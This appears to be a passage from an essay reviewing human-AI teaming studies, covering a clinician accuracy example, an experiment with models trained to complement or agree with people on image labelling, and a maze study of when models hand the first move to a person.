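Suppose a clinician is confident on half her cases and right on 90% of those, but right on only 50% of the rest. A model is right on 90% of the cases where she is unsure, but agrees with her on only half of the confident ones. Suppose also that she follows the model on unsure cases as often as it agrees with her on confident ones. She then follows it half the time, which raises her accuracy to 70% on the unsure cases and 80% overall. If the model agreed with her on 95% of the confident cases, her accuracy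 would be 88% on the unsure cases and 89% overall.

Amin and colleagues train one model to copy people's answers where people are confident and another to learn the correct answers where people are unsure. They argue that a single model can't do both well. The system can't observe the person's confidence, so it shows the advice of whichever model is more confident.

The test used pictures of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and dog breeds, which they often confuse. It simulated people using 4,644 annotations of 500 images. Working alone, the simulated people were right 65.1% of the time.

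| Advice from | Model alone | Person with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained for accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Model trained to agree | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Model trained to complement | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, the more confident advises | 82.6% | 75.1% |

As Bansal and colleagues predicted, the single model trained for the team gives better team results than the model trained for accuracy, although it is less accurate alone. The case for using two models is weaker. Amin and colleagues stopped training each network at about 65% accuracy to leave room for human contributions, but the pair is almost 13 points more accurate than the model trained for accuracy, so much of the team's gain may come from better advice. The pair alone also scores 7.5 points higher than the person using its advice, so in this test the person made the result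 worse.

The benefit of agreement is also an assumption of the simulation, not a finding about people. In the simulation, agreeing with a confident person who is wrong does no harm, because that person would have ignored the advice anyway. A real clinician might have checked the dose if the model hadn't confirmed her mistake.

### Who gets the next move

The maze games in *Who Takes the Lead?* involved real people, but only four. Besides GPT 5.6 Sol, Li and colleagues tested two other models that could solve the maze alone. Like GPT 5.6 Sol, both gave the person the first move mainly when the person's route was shorter.

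The amount of human involvement is a poor measure of collaboration. Command R, the weakest model, gave the person the first move in 42.5% of games overall, compared with 27.5% for GPT 5.6 Sol. But it did so more often when the two routes were equal (55%) than when the person's was shorter (42.5%). Teams with Command R reached the target in 17.5% to 45% of games, depending on the starting positions, while teams with GPT 5.6 Sol reached it in every game.

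The models could hand over a move with or without recommending a direction, but none of them gave the person the first move without a recommendation. That was reasonable in the maze, where the model saw the whole map and the person saw only the nearby cells. In a clinic, where the model defers because its answer is doubtful, the same behaviour would show the nurse that doubtful answer.
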